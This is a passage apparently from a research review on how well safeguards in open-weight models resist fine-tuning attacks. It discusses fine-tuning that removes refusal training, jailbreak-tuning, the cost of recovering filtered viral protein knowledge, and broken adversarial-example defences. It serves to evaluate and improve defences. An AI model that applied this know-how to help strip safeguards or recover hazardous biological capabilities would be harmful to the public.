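They tested six defences on each of four chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, an unlearning method and VAA, which gives extra weight in safety training to the examples a model forgets most easily. They attacked the 24 defended models and the four originals with low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Each attack made three passes through the data, in 3,375 steps. They ran the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on the originals.

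Each run produced 21 checkpoints (copies of the weights), closely spaced at first and further apart later. At each checkpoint the model answered 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the attack data, and an automatic grader gave each answer a StrongREJECT score. Harmfulness is the average of these scores.

In all 72 defended runs, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. Most of the defended models became harmful during the first pass through the data, over about the same range of training as the undefended ones. Llama-2 with Vaccine, for instance, went from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate. On Llama-3.1 at the same rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

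VAA on Zephyr was the exception. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, but this model was less capable than the original before the attack.

Zloczower and colleagues note that they used one seed per run, one dataset, one training objective and a finite budget. They also note that they varied the number of passes through the data but not the number of different examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who has more examples. Using one seed makes the details of any single run less certain than the overall result, which held for all 24 defended models.

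A developer could also object that the tested defences differ somewhat from the published ones. Zloczower and colleagues trained the defended models themselves, and they adapted the unlearning method, originally built to remove biology knowledge, to protect refusals instead. The results for that method are therefore weak evidence about the original version. But the attack was not tailored to any defence, and an adaptive attacker could probably do better.

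### How to read a cost curve

For each run, Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness against the number of tokens of harmful answers the attacker has trained on so far. A black line shows the undefended model under the same attack.

The recovery time is the point where the curve first crosses a harmfulness threshold that the reader chooses. The delay from the defence is the ratio of the defended model's recovery time to the undefended model's. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, equal horizontal distances mean equal ratios. The reader also has to check capability at the same point, on a second plot.

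The spacing of the checkpoints limits the precision of the measured delay. Suppose the undefended model crosses the threshold somewhere between the checkpoints at steps 70 and 104, and the defended model crosses between steps 225 and 331. The defended model could then take as little as 2.2 times as many steps (225/104) or as much as 4.7 times as many (331/70). More checkpoints would narrow the range, but each one adds answers to grade. The full experiment, including four extra undefended models, already had 2,016 checkpoints and about two million answers.

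A model's peak harmfulness can matter more than its final harmfulness. At the highest learning rate, Qwen3 with VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. An attacker who had saved copies during training could use the more harmful one, provided it was still capable enough.

The learning-rate schedule also affects the curves' shape. The rate rose for the first 337 steps, so 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within the warm-up. If the rise was linear, the first 104 steps together moved the weights about as far as 16 steps at the full rate could have. Zloczower and colleagues therefore warn that the early checkpoints don't show how little training an attacker would need with a shorter schedule.

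Later in the run, the learning rate declined towards zero along a cosine curve. By the same arithmetic, the last 1,083 steps, about a third of the run, account for only about 6% of the sum of the learning rates. Results that stay flat over these steps, including those for VAA on Zephyr, may do so because the attack had almost stopped. An attacker who wanted to continue could raise the rate again.

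### Above the release level, or level with no defence

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the defended models started close to zero, where almost any change would be a rise. The smallest rise, 0.022, is equivalent to 22 of the 1,000 questions going from a refusal to a perfect answer while the rest stayed the same. A defence that allowed only this much would be very good by current standards. A rise in every run refutes the claim that training has no effect at all, but few developers make that claim.

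The comparison with the undefended model is more informative because it shows what the attack can do without a defence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness of 0.528. The best of them reached 0.515, or 97.5% of the undefended value, so the defences had almost no effect by the end of that attack.

The defences may still have slowed the attack. A defended model could take ten times as long to become harmful as an undefended one and still finish at the same level, especially if the attack data limits how harmful any model can become. The final scores show whether any protection is left after a given amount of training, but the earlier part of the curve is needed to see how long it lasted.

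### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay is the extra effort it demands of the attacker, so a threefold delay matters more when the attack would take a long time without a defence. In the SpecDef experiments, TAR's threefold delay added only 46 steps, which take very little time or money. Tripling the length of an attack that already took a month would be a serious obstacle.

A delay can hinder attackers more while they are still searching for a training setting that works, because people who try many settings want to abandon bad runs early. If a defence makes every run look unsuccessful for the first 500 steps, as TAR did in some of its developers' attacks, an attacker who stops at step 300 will discard settings that would have worked. To avoid this, they have to run every trial for longer, without knowing how much longer. The extra difficulty disappears once somebody publishes a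 working setting and the number of steps it needs.

Delaying the removal of a safeguard also helps prevent accidental removal. A company that needs only 200 steps of fine-tuning for its own task will stop before it reaches step 600, where the safeguard would fail.

### A single score for the whole run

Cost curves are hard to rank, so Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce each one to a single number. They object to measuring a model only at the end of an attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state.

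TamperTest measures the model at release and after every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the product of the two:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

The formula in the paper does not divide by the length of the run, $T$, but the published scores are all below 1, which implies that they were divided by it. The formula multiplies safety by capability at each point in the run before adding up the results, so a model cannot score well by being safe at one point and capable at another.

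The score is an average over time, so very different curves can produce the same value. Suppose two models both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout the attack and have these invented WMDP-Bio scores:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Model B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Model A's product is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 at the first three measurements and 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 at the last three. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 165, and dividing it by 500 gives 0.33. Model B's product is 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 throughout, so its score is also 0.33.

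Model A had a working safeguard that collapsed between steps 200 and 300. Model B already had much of the knowledge at release, and the attack changed nothing. At a harmfulness threshold of 60%, A fails by step 300 and B passes. At 40%, B fails before the attack begins, while A holds for at least 200 steps. Readers can't tell from the score whether the attack broke a working safeguard or the model already had the knowledge at release.

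The ranking also depends on when the tester stops the attack. After 200 steps, model A leads model B 0.45 to 0.33. If the attack continues to 1,000 steps and nothing else changes, A drops to 0.27 and B stays at 0.33.

The published ranking has the same problem. Among eleven models, the highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no tamper-resistant training. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's activations during training, scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. That 0.005 difference is much smaller than the 0.022 change in Llama 3.1's score when Dahlgren and Muhamed reduced the batch size from 8 to 4. They tested the effect of batch size on only one model, but describe the rankings as robust to it.

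TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the main table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Its average capability of 0.144 also suggests this. The result could count as a success under the definition of tamper resistance that allows a safeguard to work by ruining the attacked model, but TamperTest counts it as a failure because Dahlgren and Muhamed require a resistant model to stay capable during the attack.

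## The cost of undoing a safeguard compared with training from scratch

Steps and tokens measure how long an attack runs, but they don't show whether that is a lot. A good yardstick is the from-scratch cost, which is what an attacker would pay to get the same ability by training a new model, without using the protected one. If $R$ is the real effort and $F$ is the from-scratch cost in the same unit, the cost ratio is

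$$\rho = \frac{R}{F}$$

With a ratio of 0.01, the protected model still saves the attacker 99% of the work. A safeguard can do no better than a ratio of 1, where the attacker gains nothing from the release, because an attacker can always ignore the protected model and train one from scratch. Overwriting the protected model's weights with random numbers and training it again is also technically an attack on it, and costs $F$.

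*Self-Destructing Models* aimed to reach this ceiling, so that "an adversary would rather start from scratch". It measures the attacker's saving as a difference, $F - R$. For attackers with little data, it compares the released model with a randomly initialised one after both have trained on the same few examples. The experiment tested only this second measure. After MLAC, the small BERT-style model was about as bad at identifying gender as a randomly initialised one, even when the attacker tried 50 settings.

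The same experiment shows how little a defence can achieve when training from scratch is easy. In the original data, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Starting from a pretrained model would have saved an attacker almost no work, so a defence had almost no advantage to remove. The researchers had to replace all the pronouns with "they" to make the task hard enough to be worth blocking.

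Testers know only the measured effort $M$, which is never lower than the real effort $R$, so using $M/F$ can make a safeguard look better than it is. Overestimating $F$ lowers the ratio and can make the safeguard look worse.

A ratio close to the ceiling is possible if the attacker never gets a complete model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar ratio for models that many strangers train together over the internet. Each participant holds only some of the layers, and the system regularly transforms neighbouring layers in ways that cancel out. Layers collected at different times therefore don't fit together, and making them work by fine-tuning took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. This protection isn't available for an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads it gets all the layers in working order.

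### Pretraining or instruction tuning

Training "from scratch" can mean two things, with very different costs. It can mean pretraining, which starts from random weights and needs billions or trillions of tokens of text. It can also mean instruction tuning, which takes a pretrained base model that can already continue a text and trains it to follow requests.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the second meaning in *TokenBuncher*, which presents a defence of the same name against harmful reinforcement learning. In this kind of attack, the attacker supplies harmful questions without answers, a scoring model rates the attacked model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The attacks in the paper took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the paper lists three published instruction-tuning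 projects, which took 500, 1,024 and 2,560 GPU-hours. They conclude that training a harmful model from scratch takes about 270 to 1,400 times as many GPU-hours as their attacks.

The top of that range mixes hours from different chips. The 2,560-hour project used A100s, which have about a third of the peak speed of the H100s used in the other two. Its total is equivalent to about 800 H100-hours, which lowers the range to roughly 270 to 560 times the longest attack.

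These attack costs are for models without TokenBuncher, so the comparison shows how much a defence could raise them, which in dollars is not much. An H100 costs about $4 an hour, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), so the 500-hour project would cost $2,000. If the base model is public, an attacker could train that instead, so even a perfect refusal safeguard on a model of this size could cost them only about $2,000. The maximum is probably lower, because those projects used between 940,000 and 5 million examples to build good general assistants, and an attacker may not need one that good.

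Feng and colleagues assume an attacker with enough computing power for fine-tuning but not for instruction tuning. Their threat model therefore excludes anyone with a few thousand dollars and the skill to use it.

If a base model lacks dangerous knowledge because its training data was filtered, the cost of undoing the safeguard should be compared with the cost of pretraining, unless the attacker has a cheaper way to get the knowledge. Instruction tuning is the wrong comparison because it can teach a model to answer questions about viruses, but the model must learn the underlying biology elsewhere.

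### Other ways to avoid the protected model

The most an attacker needs to spend is the cost of the cheapest alternative to undoing the safeguard, which is rarely pretraining a model from scratch. An attacker can often use a different open model. *Self-Destructing Models* points out that restrictions on access fail once a single equally capable model is openly available, and the same is true of safeguards in the weights. If another open model already has the ability and no working safeguard, the attacker only needs to download it and perhaps do some fine-tuning.

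Most protected models in research papers have an unprotected version that is publicly available. TAR's starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is public, and O'Brien and colleagues released an unfiltered version of their model alongside the filtered ones. The experiments are still useful as tests of the methods, but a method protects the public only if the model that uses it is better than the unprotected alternatives, or if other developers protect their models too. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so a lead over other open models may not help for long.

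Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of another, is often cheaper than training on raw text. The attacker needs a teacher model that has the dangerous knowledge and will output it, so the cost depends partly on the teacher's own safeguards. An attacker who wants only one ability can also train a smaller, specialised model. A developer's own training bill therefore overstates the most an attacker would have to spend.

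Coding agents may reduce the skill needed to train a model from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the non-profit SecureBio to build a test of whether these agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). An attacker would still have to pay for the training run.

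### Filtering the training data

Data filtering should bring the cost ratio closer to the ceiling than other safeguards do, because the attacker has to supply some of the training that the developer left out. To filter the data, the developer first has to find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions of others.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the whole training set for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to be flagged. A small classifier could then be used to select which flagged documents to remove. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $11,500 at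 $4 per GPU-hour.

The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which was enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50% on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

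Four attacks, two using full fine-tuning and two using low-rank fine-tuning, then trained the models on the 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also passed a test for hidden knowledge like the one Qi and colleagues proposed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

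Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic without knowing anything precise.

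Filters also vary in how much they remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. This cut the model's score on a harmful-capabilities test by 33%, measured relative to guessing, so the model kept much of what the test measures.

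### A 10,000-step attack for $50

The attack on the filtered models took about 13 exaFLOPs, where an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations. By the same estimate of six operations per weight per token, pretraining took

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, or about 23,000 exaFLOPs. The attack therefore cost about 0.055% as much as pretraining. If the safeguard was still holding at the end, recovery with this attack setting would cost more than that, but other settings may be cheaper, as the SpecDef experiments suggest.

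Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run of this kind costs about $50, for 10 hours on an H200 at $5 an hour. They base this on O'Brien and colleagues' report that the attacks took 17 hours on two H200s, which they take to be the total for all four runs. The operation count supports this reading, since an H100, which has about the same peak speed as an H200, would need 10.4 hours for 13 exaFLOPs at 34% of its peak.

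O'Brien and colleagues say that their models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues, describing the same result, say that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that this much fine-tuning "is not a very large amount". The attack costs $50, whereas pretraining the model would cost about $75,000 at the H100 price and speed used above.

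### Recovery in protein models

According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights. The study by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, tested how well filtering holds up in protein language models. These models represent a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid, and learn by predicting hidden letters. Biologists can use them to predict, for example, whether a mutation will damage a protein.

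They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, with one of four filters or none.

| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
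| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

The 3-billion-parameter model had only the two broadest filters. Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the correlation between the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results fell by 0.124. At 650 million it fell by 0.068, and the smaller models showed no significant change. Larger models lost more because their unfiltered versions had learned more about viruses.

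In the largest model with the tier 1 filter, about 78% of the loss in letter prediction came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about mutations in the influenza family barely changed, so an attacker interested in influenza had little to recover.

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the tier 1 filter removes. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. Recovering letter prediction in the 3-billion-parameter model was the most expensive case, taking 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. The ability to predict the effects of mutations came back sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

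Pretraining the same model took roughly

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, or 5,700 exaFLOPs. Recovery therefore cost between 0.25% and 0.42% as much as pretraining. At the study's prices, the pretraining run would cost about $19,000, so a perfect safeguard could not have added more than that to the attacker's computing bill.

Those figures are for the slowest group of proteins to recover, mainly those of viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, this group took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. The most worrying proteins were among those that took the least compute. Proteins from dangerous pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, and those from influenza A and the other human-infecting viruses had already recovered at the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, which costs about $2.

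Undoing the safeguard also took little compute for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that, with the 7-billion-parameter version, they needed less than an hour on one H100 to bring out the capability they were testing for.

### Larger models

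In the protein study, the compute needed for recovery rose steeply with model size. The table shows the results for the slowest group. The token counts follow from the published compute figures and the spacing of the tests.

| Parameters | Compute to recover | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 920 million–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
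| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 790 million–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

Undoing the filtering takes more compute in larger models, partly because they use more compute per token. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also set them back further, and this had the greater effect. The number of tokens needed, as a share of pretraining tokens, clearly grew between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the ranges overlap, so the share may have stopped growing.

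Rathi and Radford (2026) found the opposite trend in language models, where restoring filtered knowledge took a smaller share of a model's pretraining compute as models got larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Some of their filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical words and phrases within them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers, at whichever learning rate worked fastest, until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

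The two results may be compatible. Suppose recovery takes 100 million tokens for a small model and 500 million for one ten times larger. If both models had the same number of pretraining tokens, as in the protein study, recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would rise fivefold. Rathi and Radford instead gave larger models proportionally more pretraining data. If the larger model had ten times as many pretraining tokens, the share would fall by half. The studies also differ in their data, filters and training objectives, so the amount of pretraining data may be only part of the explanation.

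Rathi and Radford's headline result is a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. This figure describes how much the model failed to learn before release, not how much effort an attacker would need to undo the filtering. For document filtering, the slowdown was about thirtyfold.

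Filtering had a much smaller advantage in their fine-tuning results. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues. Completely hiding the medical words from the model raised this to 13 times. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only whole documents and found a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added after pretraining, but they used different comparison methods and tested with multiple-choice questions instead of text prediction. The size of filtering's advantage evidently depends on the filter and on how testers define recovery.

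Nobody has measured these costs for a model near the frontier. If a ratio of 0.4% held for a model that cost $100 million to train, recovery would cost $400,000, which most individuals could not pay. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But $100 million is over 5,000 times the cost of their largest pretraining run. If the ratio falls with size, as Rathi and Radford found, the attacker would pay much less than $400,000.

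### Costs beyond compute

The dollar figures above cover one successful run on rented chips. An attacker also needs data, and its cost depends on the field. Most viral protein sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate. Good text on hazardous biology is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on fine-tuning data. They also say it is poorly understood how the effort spent on such data affects the attack.

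Data costs can greatly raise the cost ratio, because undoing a safeguard and training a new model both require the same dangerous text. If that text costs $20,000, then for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a $50 attack costs $20,050 and training from scratch costs $95,000, so the ratio rises from under 0.1% to 21%. Almost all of the protection would come from the scarcity of the text, and that protection would disappear if someone shared a suitable collection. Attacks on refusal training need much less data, and those that use reinforcement learning don't even need example answers.

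GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that undoing a data filter has historically taken skill as well as time. But a stronger safeguard of the same kind doesn't necessarily take more skill to undo. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and expertise to run thousands more. Most of the skill is needed regardless of the number of steps, and coding agents could reduce how much an attacker needs.

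Failed runs add to the bill, though at these prices not by much. Twenty attempts at $50 each come to $1,000.

The estimates also leave out the effort of checking whether the training has worked, which is harder to judge for laboratory help than for a multiple-choice test. Maiwald and colleagues could stop when the filtered model matched an unfiltered one. An attacker usually has no unfiltered model to compare with, and if they did, they could use it instead. They may therefore train for longer than necessary, or pay an expert to check the results.

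Other considerations lower the estimate. Maiwald and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, with one learning rate, and they say that cheaper attacks plausibly exist. They also cautiously assumed that chips run at 34% of peak speed, but large training runs have reached 38% to 43%. At 43%, the $79 attack would cost about $62. An attacker may not need to recover everything the filter removed. And if the first successful attacker shares the result, nobody else has to pay these costs.

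### Whom these sums deter

A price of $50 to $80 would not stop anyone serious about making a biological weapon, since laboratory equipment and materials would cost far more. It might put off someone who is merely curious, though the work involved probably would first. GovAI describes filtering as a way to slow down or deter adversaries rather than block them. For text models, filtering mostly deters people who can't find or judge suitable training data, but for protein models the data are public, so it mostly deters people who don't know how to fine-tune a model.

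For models of this size, a better safeguard could raise an attacker's costs only up to the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. For the two filtered models, that is about $19,000 and $75,000 in computing costs, which a well-funded group could afford but many individuals could not.

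## Attack strategies the tests did not include

The previous section covers the effort required for attacks that somebody has tried, but an attacker may think of a new one. This is the most general reason to doubt a tamper-resistance test, because it applies even when the testers have made no mistakes.

### The argument from unforeseen attacks

The argument has three premises:

1. The developer has to finish the defence before releasing the model and can't change it afterwards.
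2. The attacker can study the weights, and usually a paper about the defence, before choosing an attack.
3. There are too many ways to modify a model for anyone to list them all.

A model may pass any fixed set of tests and still fail against an attack outside that set, so a pass gives only limited assurance. An attacker needs only one way around a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this imbalance in research on image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

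Developers can't change a model once people have downloaded it, but they can delay the full release. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a small group gets access first. If that group includes people who try to break the safeguard, the developer can still fix the weaknesses they find. After the full release, the defence stays the same while attackers gain better fine-tuning methods and more capable coding agents. But the model also ages while attackers work, so one that takes three years to break is three years old by the time they can use it.

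Attackers can always see the weights, but they may not understand the defence, especially if the developer keeps the method secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise against relying on this secrecy. They follow the cryptographic principle of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if nobody can extract it and it is easy to replace after a leak, but a secret inside weights that people have already downloaded cannot be replaced.

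There are too many modifications to test them all, as fine-tuning alone gave 20,000 settings on a coarse grid. But a mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of attacks without testing any of them. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will cause a mistake. Carlini and colleagues point out that these proofs cover only the images checked, and that the best unproven defences appeared far stronger. The proof behind SpecDef is a step towards a similar guarantee for fine-tuning, but it doesn't hold against an attacker who knows the method.

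The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion is vague, since "limited assurance" could mean almost none or quite a lot. Random testing gives little assurance against rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Testers who look for it deliberately should do much better. The argument also applies to good and bad defences alike, so it can't show that any particular one is weak. To judge a particular defence, it helps to know how often defences that passed their developers' tests have later failed.

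### Broken defences against adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples has a long record of such failures. An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered version, the attacker has to keep the difference $\mathcal{D}$ within a fixed limit:

$$\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

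The difference can be measured, for example, as the largest change to any pixel. Attackers usually use gradients to search within the limit. This resembles training, except that each step changes the picture instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but could no longer be found by following the gradients. Some of these defences passed each picture through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. The researchers ran that step as normal but calculated the gradients as if it left the picture unchanged, which was accurate enough for the attack to work. With this and similar techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences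 completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits in the original papers.

TAR's unstable first steps look like another example of this. The defence seems to have disrupted the attacker's training without removing what the attacker wanted, and a longer warm-up was enough to get past it.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients. One is that an attack still fails with no limit on $\epsilon$, the size of the change it can make to an image. An attacker who can replace the whole image can always fool the classifier, so the attack itself must be flawed. The same check works for fine-tuning. An attacker with enough data and computation can always retrain a model completely, so if every attack fails however long it runs, the attacks are probably badly designed.

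Such checks can reveal that a test is bad, but a test that passes them may still be bad. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing them. Carlini and colleagues published a much longer checklist and warned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

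*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been through adaptive tests, and got past every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that introduced the defences. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for variety, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported on every defence they selected.

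This is good evidence that developers miss attacks on their own defences even when they look for them. Qi and colleagues draw the same parallel with safeguards for open-weight models and note that image defences were still failing in this way in 2024.

One approach, adversarial training, has survived. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a model trained this way, it still classified 47% of the pictures correctly, whereas six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients fell to 9% or less. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still works. However, adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and doesn't protect against kinds of change outside its threat model.

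### Where the comparison is weak

Some differences between the two fields make the record look even worse for tamper resistance. An image attacker can make only small changes to the image, while a fine-tuning attacker can change the weights by any amount. The owner of a broken image classifier can also often replace it, whereas a developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

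The success of adversarial training may not carry over to tamper resistance either, because it relies on the simulated attacker searching a small space fairly thoroughly. TAR uses the same idea, but its simulated attacker runs 64 steps of fine-tuning at one of two learning rates, which is far weaker than the worst attack possible. Tramèr and colleagues also found in image defences that a model trained against a weak attack won't resist stronger ones.

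Other differences favour the defender. An attacker can usually fool an image classifier by causing any of many wrong answers, but someone attacking a language model wants correct and useful answers about a difficult subject. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker can't extract the answers from its weights and has to supply the knowledge. None of the broken image defences works like data filtering, so their failures provide little evidence about it. Those failures are much more relevant to refusal training and unlearning, where the knowledge may still be in the model.

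Researchers on adversarial examples also assume an attacker who will spend unlimited effort, and ask whether any attack exists within the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. Tamper-resistance claims are about how much effort an attack takes. An unforeseen attack doesn't refute such a claim if it exceeds the stated budget $B$ or falls outside the stated set $A$, although it may show that the claim has little practical value.

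### 40 trials for each attack

Testers can cover more of the possible attacks by automating the search. TamperBench, the search by Hossain and colleagues mentioned earlier, tried 40 settings for each of nine kinds of attack on each of 21 models, or 7,560 trials in all. Two of the attacks train the model on harmless data, to imitate accidents. Six train it on harmful data in various forms, including other languages and jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful requests with jailbreak prompts. The last disturbs the model's internal activations as it runs.

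Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and low-rank fine-tuning 0.81, so the more elaborate jailbreak-tuning added little once the search had found good settings.

The figure of 0.74 is less informative for some models, because several were base models and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any attack. The models with added defences are more informative. CRL, a method that separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless content, lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 0.88 to 0.87. TAR lowered it by 0.12, but had also removed much of the model's general ability before the attack. Smaller searches on two larger models gave no sign that size improves resistance. With low-rank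 fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Those defended models came from the defences' own developers. Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models, but the average score still reached at least 0.70.

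A developer could object that this comparison is unfair, because the attack settings were tuned over 40 tries and the defence settings were not tuned at all. Several of the defences were also designed for a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They then searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned models.

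Tuning helped against the weak attack. With Booster, the score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. With TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are real gains, since the attacker ran a new search after the defence was final. Against the full-strength attack, every version still ended at 0.82 or higher.

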